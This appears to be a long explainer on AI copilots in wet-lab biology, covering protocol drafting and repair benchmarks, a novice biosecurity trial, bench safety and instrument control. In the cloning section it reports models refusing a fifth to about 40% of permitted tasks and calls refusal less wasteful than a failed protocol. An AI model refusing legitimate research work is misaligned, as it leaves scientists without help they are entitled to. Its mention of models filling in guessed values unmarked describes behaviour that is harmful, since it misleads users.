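A copilot drafting a protocol first looks for a method to start from. Maginative's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Life Sciences with Benchling, PubMed Integration* describes how Claude can search PubMed and retrieve past experiments from Benchling, an electronic lab notebook, with links to the originals. The copilot then identifies what differs in the new experiment, such as a smaller volume or another enzyme, and rewrites the steps affected.

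This rewriting often introduces errors, because changing one step may require changing another. If the published method omits a detail, the model may fill in a typical value without marking it as a guess. If the draft combines two methods, the buffer from one may not suit the enzyme from the other. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, note that leading language models often generate incomplete protocols. A laboratory's own records show which version worked there, which helps if the copilot can tell successful runs from failed ones.

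### Four kinds of error

*BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) sorts protocol errors into four kinds: a wrong action, a wrong object, a wrong parameter and a violated prerequisite, where a step needs something no earlier step has provided. The examples in the table come from PCR, a routine method for copying one stretch of DNA many times. PCR uses two short pieces of DNA, called the "forward" and "reverse" primers, to mark the ends of the stretch.

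| Kind of error | Example | Would a reader notice? | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | "Spin the tube to mix it", although spinning only collects the liquid at the bottom | Yes, anyone who has run a PCR | Weak or uneven copying |
| Wrong object | The forward primer appears twice and the reverse primer is missing | Yes, if the names are clear | No product |
| Wrong parameter | The primers bind at 65°C instead of 58°C | Rarely, since both temperatures are common | Little or no product |
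| Violated prerequisite | A step adds "10 micromolar primer", but no step dilutes the 100 micromolar stock | Only by tracing the tube back to its source | Often unwanted short products |

Large errors in a protocol's parameters are easier to notice than small ones. If a draft for a litre of phosphate-buffered saline calls for 80 grams of salt instead of 8, anyone who has made the buffer will see the mistake, but 9 grams might go unnoticed.

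Shao and colleagues used language models to plant such errors in short protocols and trained a small model, BioPRM, to find them. The table below gives the results for October 2026. A false alarm in the table is a correct step that the model marked as wrong.

| Model | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 70% | 1.6% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57% | 8.4% | 41% |
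| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56% | 10.6% | 36% |

About one step in nine was wrong in this test. If only one in fifty were wrong in a real draft, about half of the steps BioPRM flagged would be real errors, compared with only one in eight of those GPT-6 Luna flagged. A scientist who gets seven false alarms for every real error may soon stop reading the flags. As with data extraction, overall accuracy is misleading here, because GPT-6 Luna judged 88.3% of the steps correctly, but a program that approved every step would have scored 88.5%.

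BioPRM had the most trouble with violated prerequisites, finding and correctly labelling only 49% of them. Each step in such a protocol can be correct by itself, so the checker has to track what is in every tube. BioPRM also had an advantage over the general models because it was trained on errors generated in the same way as those in the test. None of the protocols had more than seven steps, and the study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it provides little evidence of how well the strongest models check a long, real protocol.

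### Explaining a failure and adapting a method

Scientists also use copilots to work out why a protocol failed. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a large set of biology tests, includes 125 such problems, called ProtocolQA2. For each one, a biologist took a real protocol and introduced an error that would clearly ruin the experiment, such as a changed incubation temperature. The model gets the altered protocol and a description of the bad result, and has to identify the one error that caused it.

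On Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2* leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored 61.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4% and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 50.4%, all with tools. The runs date from January to March 2026, and the leaderboard has no results for later models. Small gaps between models mean little, since two runs of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5 with tools, scored 31.4% and 51.2%.

An older version of the test gave more favorable results. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude had scored 83% on it, compared with 79% for people (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*). That version was multiple choice. Picking an error from a short list is easier than finding it in a long document, and a scientist whose PCR has failed has no such list to pick from.

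*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is a Benchling test of 149 questions, drawn from the differences between 96 published protocols and versions modified by scientists who use Benchling. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each question. An answer earns points for dealing with the consequences of a change, including its effects on later steps. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 47.1%, and the other seven models earned between 34.1% and 45.7%. The study did not test the models that have come out since.

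A score of 59.2% reflects the points earned, not the share of answers that would have worked. An answer can earn most of the points but miss a critical detail, or lose several points for harmless omissions. The scores are also uncertain because the grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, was one of the models tested. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the questions, every model's score rose, and Claude Opus 5's own score rose most, from 55.0% to 65.6%. Claude Opus 5 came first under both graders, so its lead is more reliable than the exact percentages.

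No people took the test, and the researchers chose difficult questions, so a human colleague might not have done much better. Benchling also has a commercial reason to draw attention to these gaps, since it offers to help companies evaluate AI. Still, the mistakes its president describes in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* (Singhal) are plausible. Models accepted a measurement without considering calibration, treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, and missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. Avoiding such mistakes takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down, so little of it appears in the models' training text.

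### Planning a whole cloning experiment

The most recent scores come from a second Benchling test, which covers molecular cloning, or building a plasmid with a chosen DNA sequence. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI systems 50 plasmid requests, with files describing the available DNA. A simulator ran each proposed protocol step by step. The protocol passed only if it ended with a single product that exactly matched the target.

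In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed in 27.0% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 19.0%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16.4%, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 15.6% and Gemini 4 Argon in 15.2%. Gemini refused about a fifth of the requests, which counted as failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which the study did not test.

An earlier cloning test in LABBench2 had only 14 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 35.7%, according to Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard. In a separate run described in the UK AI Security Institute's *LABBench2*, GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of the tasks on biosecurity grounds. A refusal lowers a model's score, but it wastes less of a scientist's time than a protocol that fails in the lab.

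In 246 of GPT-6 Astra's 365 failures, the first fault that stopped the protocol was in the primers. A common fault across the eight systems was pairing primers that would each work alone but would stick to each other or need different temperatures. The simulator applies fixed limits, so it may have rejected some primers that would work in a real tube. It also can't reproduce everything that goes wrong at a bench.

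These failure rates are far above the 10% assumed in the hypothetical time comparison for a protocol that uses irreplaceable samples. If the chance of an error were 73% and nothing else changed, the average time for using the copilot without a pilot run would rise from about 7 hours to 45. The real difference should be smaller, because everyday adaptations are easier than these cloning tasks and people also make more mistakes on hard tasks.

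GPT-6 Astra did better with repeated attempts, solving 36 of the 50 tasks at least once when given ten tries at each. A laboratory with a similar simulator could therefore ask for ten drafts and keep one that passes. Without a simulator, someone has to work out which of ten convincing drafts is right.

A simulator also can't check whether the experiment will answer the scientist's question. In another 15 tasks, the systems had to decide which plasmids to build. In one task, the experiment had to show whether a cell's protein-making machinery reads through a stop signal in its instructions or stops and restarts further on. Of the 39 sets of plasmids submitted, 38 included four of the five plasmids the experiment needed. None of the 39 included the fifth, a control that distinguishes the two explanations, even though several of the written answers mentioned restarting. This is an assay-level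 error, one that lets a protocol run without fault but spoils the measurement.

### Repairing a faulty protocol

A copilot that finds an error also has to correct it without disturbing the rest of the protocol. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this, built around the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The system marks a suspicious passage, proposes a small change and compares the new version with the original. If the change fails this comparison, it tries again, up to 12 times. It records the reason and evidence for each change, and leaves a question for a person when it lacks the information to decide.

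The researchers inserted one error into each of 2,000 protocols and tested whether the system could identify the kind of error and repair it. They gave two points for a full repair and one for a partial repair, then converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. The table compares Claude Opus 5 with a version of LabCompiler that keeps notes from earlier repairs.

| Planted error | Kind identified, Claude Opus 5 | Kind identified, LabCompiler | Repair score, Claude Opus 5 | Repair score, LabCompiler |
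|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 78.4% | 93.8% | 38.9 | 44.4 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4% | 64.2% | 25.3 | 35.3 |
| Wrong value or reagent | 79.4% | 85.6% | 61.2 | 63.9 |
| Steps that contradict each other | 54.4% | 66.8% | 56.2 | 72.4 |

LabCompiler nearly always detected that a step was missing but was much worse at restoring the correct one. It only had to name the kind of error in a protocol that was certain to contain one, while BioPRM had to identify the step that would fail. This difference may explain why BioPRM had difficulty with violated prerequisites, which are usually caused by missing steps.

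Low repair scores for vague instructions are partly unavoidable. If a protocol says to add "an appropriate amount of buffer" where the original said 500 microlitres, that figure may not appear anywhere else in the text. In that case, asking the scientist is better than guessing confidently.

LabCompiler also worked on naturally occurring mistakes. Domain experts found and corrected errors in 259 protocols by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. LabCompiler identified the kind of error in 76.8% of them and had a repair score of 55.5, compared with 43.6% and 39.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone. Both used the same underlying model, so the improvement came from LabCompiler's procedure and stored notes.

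Because the benchmark consists of faulty protocols, these scores don't measure how often LabCompiler would change a correct one. Two language models judged the repairs, and nobody ran the repaired protocols in a laboratory. The October 2026 study did not compare LabCompiler with GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5. For now, LabCompiler's record of changes may be its most useful feature, because a scientist can review five proposed edits much faster than a rewritten protocol.

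### What happened when people ran a model's proposals

In a study published in December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio asked GPT-5 to improve the recipe for joining a gene to a plasmid. Scientists ran the changes it proposed and counted the resulting bacterial colonies, and the best results went into the next request. They tested 44 versions of the joining reaction over five rounds and, in a single round, 13 versions of the step that gets the plasmid into bacteria.

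The best joining reaction added two proteins that help matching DNA ends pair up, and it worked 2.6 times as well as the original. The best change to the bacterial step improved it 36-fold. Together, the two changes produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

Most of the gain came from simply concentrating the bacteria by spinning them down and removing half the liquid. Scientists generally avoid this because the cells are fragile. A reviewer who rejected every departure from normal practice would have lost the largest improvement in the study, so unusual steps are worth testing when doing so takes few resources.

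OpenAI does not report how many of the 57 proposals did worse than the original recipe. Only two ended up in the final protocol. The first tests measured each proposal just once, so the best of the 44 results is likely to be partly luck. When the scientists retested the top eight joining reactions, many showed smaller effects. The best reaction kept its effect in three repeat experiments. With either added protein alone, it did worse than the original, which is good evidence that the combination matters.

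Trial and error was unusually practical here because each round took a day or two, colonies are easy to count, and a failed proposal wasted little more than some reagents. The same approach would make no sense with the biologist's only tumour samples. OpenAI says the gains are specific to this setup and doesn't expect the new joining reaction to replace the standard one for most uses. The study tested only GPT-5, and much newer models now exist.

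### Checking one draft

In this invented example, a biologist wants to test 20 DNA samples by PCR. Her laboratory's protocol uses 50 microlitres per tube, and she asks a copilot to adapt it to 20 microlitres to save reagents. The original protocol uses each primer at a final concentration of 200 nanomolar, which the copilot wrongly converts to 2 micromolar instead of 0.2 micromolar.

She will prepare a master mix, one large batch of everything except the sample DNA, and divide it among the tubes, so an error in the mix affects every tube. All amounts in the table are in microlitres.

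| Ingredient | Laboratory's protocol | Copilot's draft | Corrected | Corrected master mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR mix, double strength | 25 | 10 | 10 | 242 |
| Forward primer, 10 micromolar | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Reverse primer, 10 micromolar | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Water | 20.5 | 1 | 8.2 | 198.4 |
| Sample DNA | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | Add to each tube |
| **Total** | **50** | **20** | **20** | **459.8** |

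The copilot reduced the water to offset the extra primer, so the volumes in the draft add up to 20 and checking the total would not reveal the error.

**Recompute the amounts.** The volume of each ingredient follows from a simple formula:

Volume to add = final concentration × total volume / stock concentration

For each primer, this gives 0.2 × 20 / 10 = 0.4 microlitres. The draft's arithmetic, 2 × 20 / 10 = 4, is also correct, but it starts from the wrong concentration. A spreadsheet or short script can catch this error if it takes the concentrations from the original protocol, but not if it takes them from the draft. A quick comparison of volumes also reveals the error without a formula. The new tubes hold 40% of the old volume, so every ingredient should shrink to 40%, but the primer volumes have quadrupled.

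**Each change from the source protocol needs a reason.** Software can compare the two protocols line by line and list every difference, and the biologist then looks for the reason behind each one. She asked for the smaller volume, but nothing explains the higher primer concentration. The draft also shortens the copying step from 60 seconds to 30, with a note that modern enzymes are faster. That is true of some enzymes, but her laboratory uses ordinary *Taq* polymerase, which copies about 1,000 DNA letters a minute and so needs about 54 seconds for her 900-letter stretch. Someone who knows the enzyme has to judge whether the reason given applies.

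Comparing the adapted protocol with the original can't reveal something that neither mentions. For example, the thermal cycler, which heats and cools the tubes, has a setting for the volume they contain, and a colleague who has used it will remember to change that from 50 to 20 microlitres. The scientist should also ask this colleague which steps tend to go wrong and what a successful reaction looks like, and should check for hazards to people before anyone starts.

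**The biologist checks the controls.** The draft has tubes only for the 20 samples. She adds a positive control, with DNA known to contain the stretch, to show that the reaction can work. She also adds a tube with water instead of DNA, to check that contaminated reagents aren't producing a false positive. The draft calls for enough mix for 22 tubes, which is 20 plus a tenth for liquid lost in pipetting. The two controls would use up that extra mix, so she makes enough for 24.2. Software can check that a protocol includes the controls on a list, but someone who understands what else could explain the result has to decide which controls belong on it.

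Before opening her samples, the biologist does a pilot run of six tubes. Three follow the old 50-microlitre protocol and three follow the corrected one. Each set has one tube with spare DNA, one positive control and one water control. If the old version works and the new one doesn't, the fault is probably in the adaptation. If both fail, she should suspect the reagents, the machine or the spare DNA. With the draft's excess primer, the water control might have shown a short product formed by primers joining to each other.

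Software can measure the size of the products, but a person has to prepare the tubes and decide whether the result is good enough to risk the real samples. Spare DNA may be cleaner than DNA from a tumour, so the next test should use one real sample, if the laboratory can afford to lose some of it. When nobody in the laboratory has run a method before, it is safer to follow the published version exactly on expendable material first, then introduce the copilot's changes one at a time.

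## Guidance at the bench and laboratory safety

A protocol that passed its pilot run can still go wrong later because a reagent has aged or someone loses track of a step. During the experiment, a copilot can answer questions, suggest why a step failed or, with a camera, compare the scientist's actions with the written protocol. But cells and reagents often can't be left for long, so the scientist has less time to check the copilot's answers than she would at a desk.

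### Working out why a step failed

A chat assistant has only the information the scientist types, says or photographs. If she writes only that her PCR failed, it can do little more than list the usual causes. To narrow that list, it needs the control results and details of what changed since the last successful run.

Suppose the biologist finds no product in any of her 20 tumour samples. If the positive control also failed, the fault is probably in the mix or the machine, but if the control worked, the problem is more likely to be the sample DNA. A copilot can explain this in seconds and rank the causes by how quickly she can rule each one out. She should test its first suggestion on spare DNA, because using up the last of the tumour DNA on a wrong guess could end the project.

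Deciding what to do next seems to be harder for AI than interpreting what has happened. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the records up to a decision and had to choose the next step. Its score was the share of criteria its answer met, out of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's own decision. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.5%. The agents may have lost some points for reasonable alternatives, because a laboratory's decision isn't always the only sensible one. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

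The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Sivakumar and colleagues similarly concluded that cloning plans seldom failed for lack of basic facts. Scientists may therefore get a better answer by asking a narrow question, such as whether the enzyme could explain the result, than by asking "What should I do now?", but they have to know enough to ask the narrow question.

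### Watching through smart glasses

LabOS (Cong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a system from Stanford and Princeton, gets some of its information from a camera instead of the scientist's description. The scientist wears light smart glasses that display the protocol one step at a time and stream video to a server in clips of about 5 to 10 seconds. On the server, a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, compares four frames per second with the protocol. It sends back the next step or a warning, which the glasses show or read aloud. In a gene-editing experiment on human stem cells, the system could flag lapses in sterile technique and wrong incubation times.

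A camera can record which tube the scientist picks up and how long it stays in a water bath. But clear liquids look the same whatever their concentrations, and no picture shows that a pipette delivers 9 microlitres instead of 10 or that a reagent stood at room temperature overnight. At four frames per second, the system could also miss a pipette tip briefly touching the bench. If the warning arrives ten seconds later, the contaminated tip may already have been in the sample.

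In 2025, general models were poor at describing laboratory procedures from video and spotting mistakes in them. Cong and colleagues collected more than 200 videos from seven researchers, and experts marked the steps and mistakes in each. On a scale of 0 to 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.86 for describing the procedure, and both it and GPT-4o scored only about 2 for spotting problems. Many newer general models now exist. The team then trained its own model on laboratory videos, and the largest version detected errors with over 90% accuracy on videos held back from training. Those videos came from the same collections as the training material, so accuracy may be lower in an unfamiliar laboratory.

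False alarms could be a nuisance here, as they could with software that checks written protocols. A system that checks a clip every 5 to 10 seconds makes 360 to 720 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about four to seven false warnings an hour. Cong and colleagues did not compare researchers working with and without LabOS, so their study shows that live guidance is possible but not that it prevents failed experiments.

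### A randomised trial with novices

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran such a comparison for chat assistants (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, between June and August 2025, to attempt five tasks. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3.

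The biosecurity study tested whether AI helps untrained people gain skills that someone could misuse. Three core tasks modelled virus production, using a virus that can't replicate by itself. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to find the methods and materials themselves. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The table shows this result with the success rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The last column gives approximate 95% intervals for the difference between the groups in percentage points, calculated from the success rates and group sizes.

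| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone | Likely range of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% | −9 to +17 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | −2 to +29 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | −15 to +9 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | −5 to +18 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | −5 to +13 |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **−9 to +6** |

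Every range includes zero, so none of these differences is firm evidence that AI helped or hurt. Cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) came closest to a clear difference, and participants with AI also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable than the main one because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

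The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but a large one is unlikely for novices using those models.

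### Why high test scores did not carry over

Experts had expected more because the models did so well on written tests. By early 2025, o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But experts write such questions, using the right terms and including the relevant facts. A novice may not know which detail matters or notice that an answer is wrong. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, tests built from published figures may also miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of daily laboratory work.

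Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photo can help explain why a step failed. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

Another explanation is tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy or knowing how hard to press a pipette. Text conveys such skills poorly, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which depends heavily on this kind of knowledge. Cloning went much worse, even though part of it is done entirely on a computer.

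Bad advice explains some of those failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reported on the AI group's chats and lab notebooks from the cloning task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right DNA, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right DNA and the right method in their last attempt, including the 12 who succeeded (41%). The models had often given incorrect advice about which DNA and method to use.

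The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, many attempts could not have worked, however skilled the person was. This is fairly good news for a working scientist, because she can check her choice of materials before starting the experiment, while a lack of manual skill shows only in the result.

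Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. That suggests a new trial would find a larger benefit, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a comparable one with newer models. Such trials are slow. This trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running. The trial tested novices, so its results may not apply to trained biologists, who are better at recognising a bad answer.

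### What hands-on scientists say

For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do physical research in fields such as nuclear fusion, neuroscience and cell biology. Most used AI mainly at their desks. They named three barriers to using it during hands-on work.

The most common concern was the damage an error could do. One neuroscience student spends six months training rats and three months building brain implants before surgery that can last 8 to 16 hours. He weighed the time AI might save against the time he would lose if it were wrong, since a dead rat would set him back months. Fusion researchers get few chances to use shared lasers, and one delayed measurement holds up everyone after them.

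The second barrier was the workplace. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks from its clean room because of contamination. In another room, wireless signals could interfere with recordings from electrodes. A biochemist whose gloves may have cells on them follows a laminated protocol that she can spray and clean. Smart glasses would free her hands, but they couldn't be used in a room that bans electronics.

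The third was tacit knowledge. A robotics researcher couldn't get useful help from ChatGPT at a remote site because she couldn't put the robot's movement into words. The biochemist said that AI could draft small pieces of an experiment but couldn't plan a day's work across several rooms, because it didn't know how her laboratory was laid out. A copilot with a floor plan and a booking calendar might plan that day better, but neither would help a researcher describe how a robot moves.

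The interviewees did find uses for AI in physical work. A primate researcher asked ChatGPT by voice which blade to use for acrylic, and a psychologist who had nearly cancelled a day of experiments used it to diagnose a faulty graphics card. Both needed help outside their own fields, and a wrong answer would soon have been obvious. Most of the group wanted future assistants to stay in the background, though several wanted an alert before a serious mistake. In the biochemist's laboratory, an incubator door left open once ended an experiment and set the work back by weeks, though a simple door sensor could catch that mistake without AI.

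The sample was small, most participants were early in their careers, and the researchers did not watch them do their experiments. The interviews are good evidence of why some scientists keep AI away from the bench, but not of how common each reason is.

### Safety advice

Scientists need to check a copilot's safety advice more strictly than its advice about a failed PCR, because the first sign of a wrong answer may be an injury. Even a copilot that explains chemistry well may leave out the most important hazard.

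Suppose a biologist asks how to disinfect liquid waste from human cells, and the copilot recommends bleach with a suitable concentration and waiting time. This is normal practice for many kinds of cell waste, but she didn't mention that the bottle also contains liquid from an RNA extraction kit. Many of these kits use guanidine salts, which can release toxic gas when mixed with bleach. Every sentence in the answer may be true, so checking them one by one won't reveal the missing warning. Because the answer is clear and detailed, she also has no reason to ask someone else, as she might have after a vague one.

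Cameras don't solve this problem. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a test of how well AI recognises laboratory hazards and plans around them, notes that many hazards are hard to see, such as transparent glassware, and that the harm is usually irreversible. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026), the open model Qwen3 identified hazards in laboratory scenes. On a scale where 1 means no missed hazards and no false alarms, it scored 0.68 from images alone and 0.87 from structured written descriptions. Its lowest score from images was 0.44, for scenes with cryogenic liquids such as liquid nitrogen. One of the main dangers of these liquids is that their gas displaces oxygen, which doesn't show in a picture. These results are for one older model, so newer ones may recognise more.

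Scientists should therefore base safety decisions on three other sources. The first is the supplier's safety data sheet, which gives a particular product's hazards, the protective equipment it requires, the materials it must be kept away from, and what to do after a spill or exposure. Scientists should get the sheet from the supplier, because a copilot may summarise one for a different concentration or a similar product.

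A data sheet covers one product, so it can't account for everything else in the waste bottle. People need to do that in a risk assessment, which covers the whole procedure, including the quantities, the room, the waste and what could go wrong. A copilot can suggest hazards to add to the assessment, but its advice shouldn't be the reason for removing one.

A trained person also has to look at the bench in person. They can confirm that the fume hood is working, read the label on the bottle and stop someone who isn't ready to work alone. Active Site withheld nearly all laboratory training from its participants, but it still required safety training and had safety officers supervise them throughout.

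### What to ask, and what to check first

A bench worker can freely ask a copilot what a step is for, what a term means or where to look in a manual. She can also ask for possible causes of a failure, or for a control that would distinguish two of them, as long as she tries the suggestions on spare material. She may want to write down her own diagnosis first, since relying on the copilot every time could weaken her skill at diagnosing failures. The copilot can also help by reading out the next step of an approved protocol and keeping time, if she can see the original protocol.

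Other questions need a second source before she acts on the answer.

| Question | Second source |
|---|---|
| How much of this should I add to the real samples? | The approved protocol and a separate calculation |
| Can I use a different reagent or kit? | The supplier's instructions, then a pilot run |
| May I change this instrument setting? | The manual or the person responsible for the instrument |
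| I made a mistake. Should I carry on? | A colleague who knows the method, before the next irreversible step |
| Do these cells look healthy? | An experienced colleague and a measurement, such as a count of living cells |
| Which gloves do I need, and can I mix these wastes? | The safety data sheets, the risk assessment and the safety officer |

During a fire, a spill or an exposure, she should follow the laboratory's emergency procedure and call for help instead of asking the copilot.

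## Connecting copilots to instruments and robots

When a copilot only gives advice, the person who carries it out at the bench may notice that something looks wrong. When the copilot controls an instrument, nobody has that chance unless someone adds a step for human review. A liquid-handling robot, which moves measured volumes between containers, can repeat one mistake in all 96 wells of a plastic plate before anyone looks.

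In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University published one of the first systems of this kind, Coscientist, which is unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist. Stoughton describes in *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner* how it turned commands such as "draw a blue diagonal" into code for a robot that put coloured liquid into wells. The team then asked for two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms. Coscientist looked them up, mostly on Wikipedia, and designed a procedure in under four minutes, using chemicals the team provided. It made a mistake in its code for a heater-shaker, then corrected it after consulting the device's manual. A researcher then analysed the products and found signs of both reactions.

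An agent can repair its code this way when the mistake stops the device. If the code is valid but specifies the wrong volume, the robot dispenses it without stopping.

### From a request to a running experiment

The Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, schedules work across a laboratory's instruments. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) gave EOS an agent that takes requests in plain language.

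Suppose a scientist asks for a purple mixture of cyan and magenta dye. The agent has a description of every device, the tasks each can perform and the permitted range for each setting. It writes a plan in structured text that lists the tasks (fetch a beaker, dispense the dyes, mix them), their settings, and which tasks must finish before others can start. The laboratory has already programmed the tasks, so the agent doesn't have to write the code that moves the robot arm.

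EOS then checks that the devices exist, that no two tasks are waiting for each other, and that every value has the right unit and is within range. It returns all the errors together, and the agent corrects the plan and resubmits it. The scientist sees the result as an editable diagram. The agent can read data freely, but it needs her approval to start a run or otherwise change the state of the laboratory.

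In tests published in May 2026, the agent's first plan needed no corrections in 63 of 65 attempts (97%) at four colour-mixing requests. One failure was a missing line in Python code, which EOS doesn't check. In the other, the agent's plan left out the step of fetching the beaker. That plan was still well formed, so it evidently passed the checks, but a real dispenser might have poured dye onto an empty stand. With two failures in 65, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%, and higher still for more complicated requests.

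Vague requests led to less obvious errors. When the researchers asked for a plan to optimise a crystallisation process, the agent aimed only for a high yield, although the laboratory's own program also aimed for purity and the removal of impurities. Once it had a tool for asking questions, it asked about the goals first. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted all ten plans for weighing a vial as correct, yet their list of the agent's errors includes assuming that the balance didn't need zeroing. A balance that is slightly off can give a wrong weight that still passes a range check.

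The agent reduces the work of entering the crystallisation plan from about 3,800 clicks and keystrokes by hand to 140. But all the laboratories in these tests were simulated, and the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, now have newer versions.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written code on a real robot. OpenAI's o4-mini-high received a supplier's instructions for joining pieces of DNA, photographs of the robot's deck, and a list of what each well contained. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the code. Its first drafts often failed to load because they used the wrong name for a plate or the wrong command for the gripper, but it fixed such errors after seeing one error message. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs produced the right DNA. With only three runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 30%.

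The model did worse when it had to test its own code in the robot maker's simulator, probably because it didn't always test thoroughly. On the real robot, a person kept reloading the script until no errors remained. A laboratory should therefore run the simulator automatically on every script, instead of relying on the model to do it.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Each kind of instrument usually needs its own connection to the agent, which can take specialists weeks or months to build. Forlini (2026) reported on 27 August 2026 that Anthropic had released a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common format for these connections. The standard uses a driver, the software that links a device to a computer, to let an agent use simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). The laboratory adds plain-language notes about details that aren't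 in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses these notes to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. A mistake in the notes could therefore mislead every agent that uses the device.

Some adjustments have to happen faster than a language model can reason. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly moved a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it understood the effect, then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, the agent's role in all four published pilots was to produce a fixed script that runs without it. People can read and test such a script before relying on it, which they can't do with decisions an agent makes during a run. But the script will repeat any error it contains, and it can't handle a problem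 nobody foresaw.

In a pilot at the drug company Genentech, protein samples foamed and caused errors. Claude treated the errors as software bugs until the researchers explained that the cause was physical. Without them, it might have kept rewriting working code. In other pilots, Carnegie Mellon researchers tested a series of doses about three times faster than before, and a controller that an agent developed for the quantum computing company QuEra restored a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Anthropic chose these examples to introduce its own standard, so a typical laboratory may have more trouble.

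### Assay-level errors

Suppose the biologist has a robot fill her PCR tubes with code written by a copilot. The robot adds DNA to the last sample and then uses the same tip to add water to the no-template control, the tube that should contain no DNA. The tip carries a trace of DNA into the control. PCR can double the number of copies in each cycle, so after 35 cycles a single molecule could become about 34 billion. The control now shows a product, and she can't tell whether the products in her samples came from the tumour or from contamination.

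This is an assay-level error, like the missing control in Benchling's cloning test. The robot's simulator accepts the code because the tip is in place, the volume fits and the arm can reach the tube. Someone reading the code could easily miss the error too, because one setting controls when the robot changes tips, and the robot uses a default if the code doesn't include that setting.

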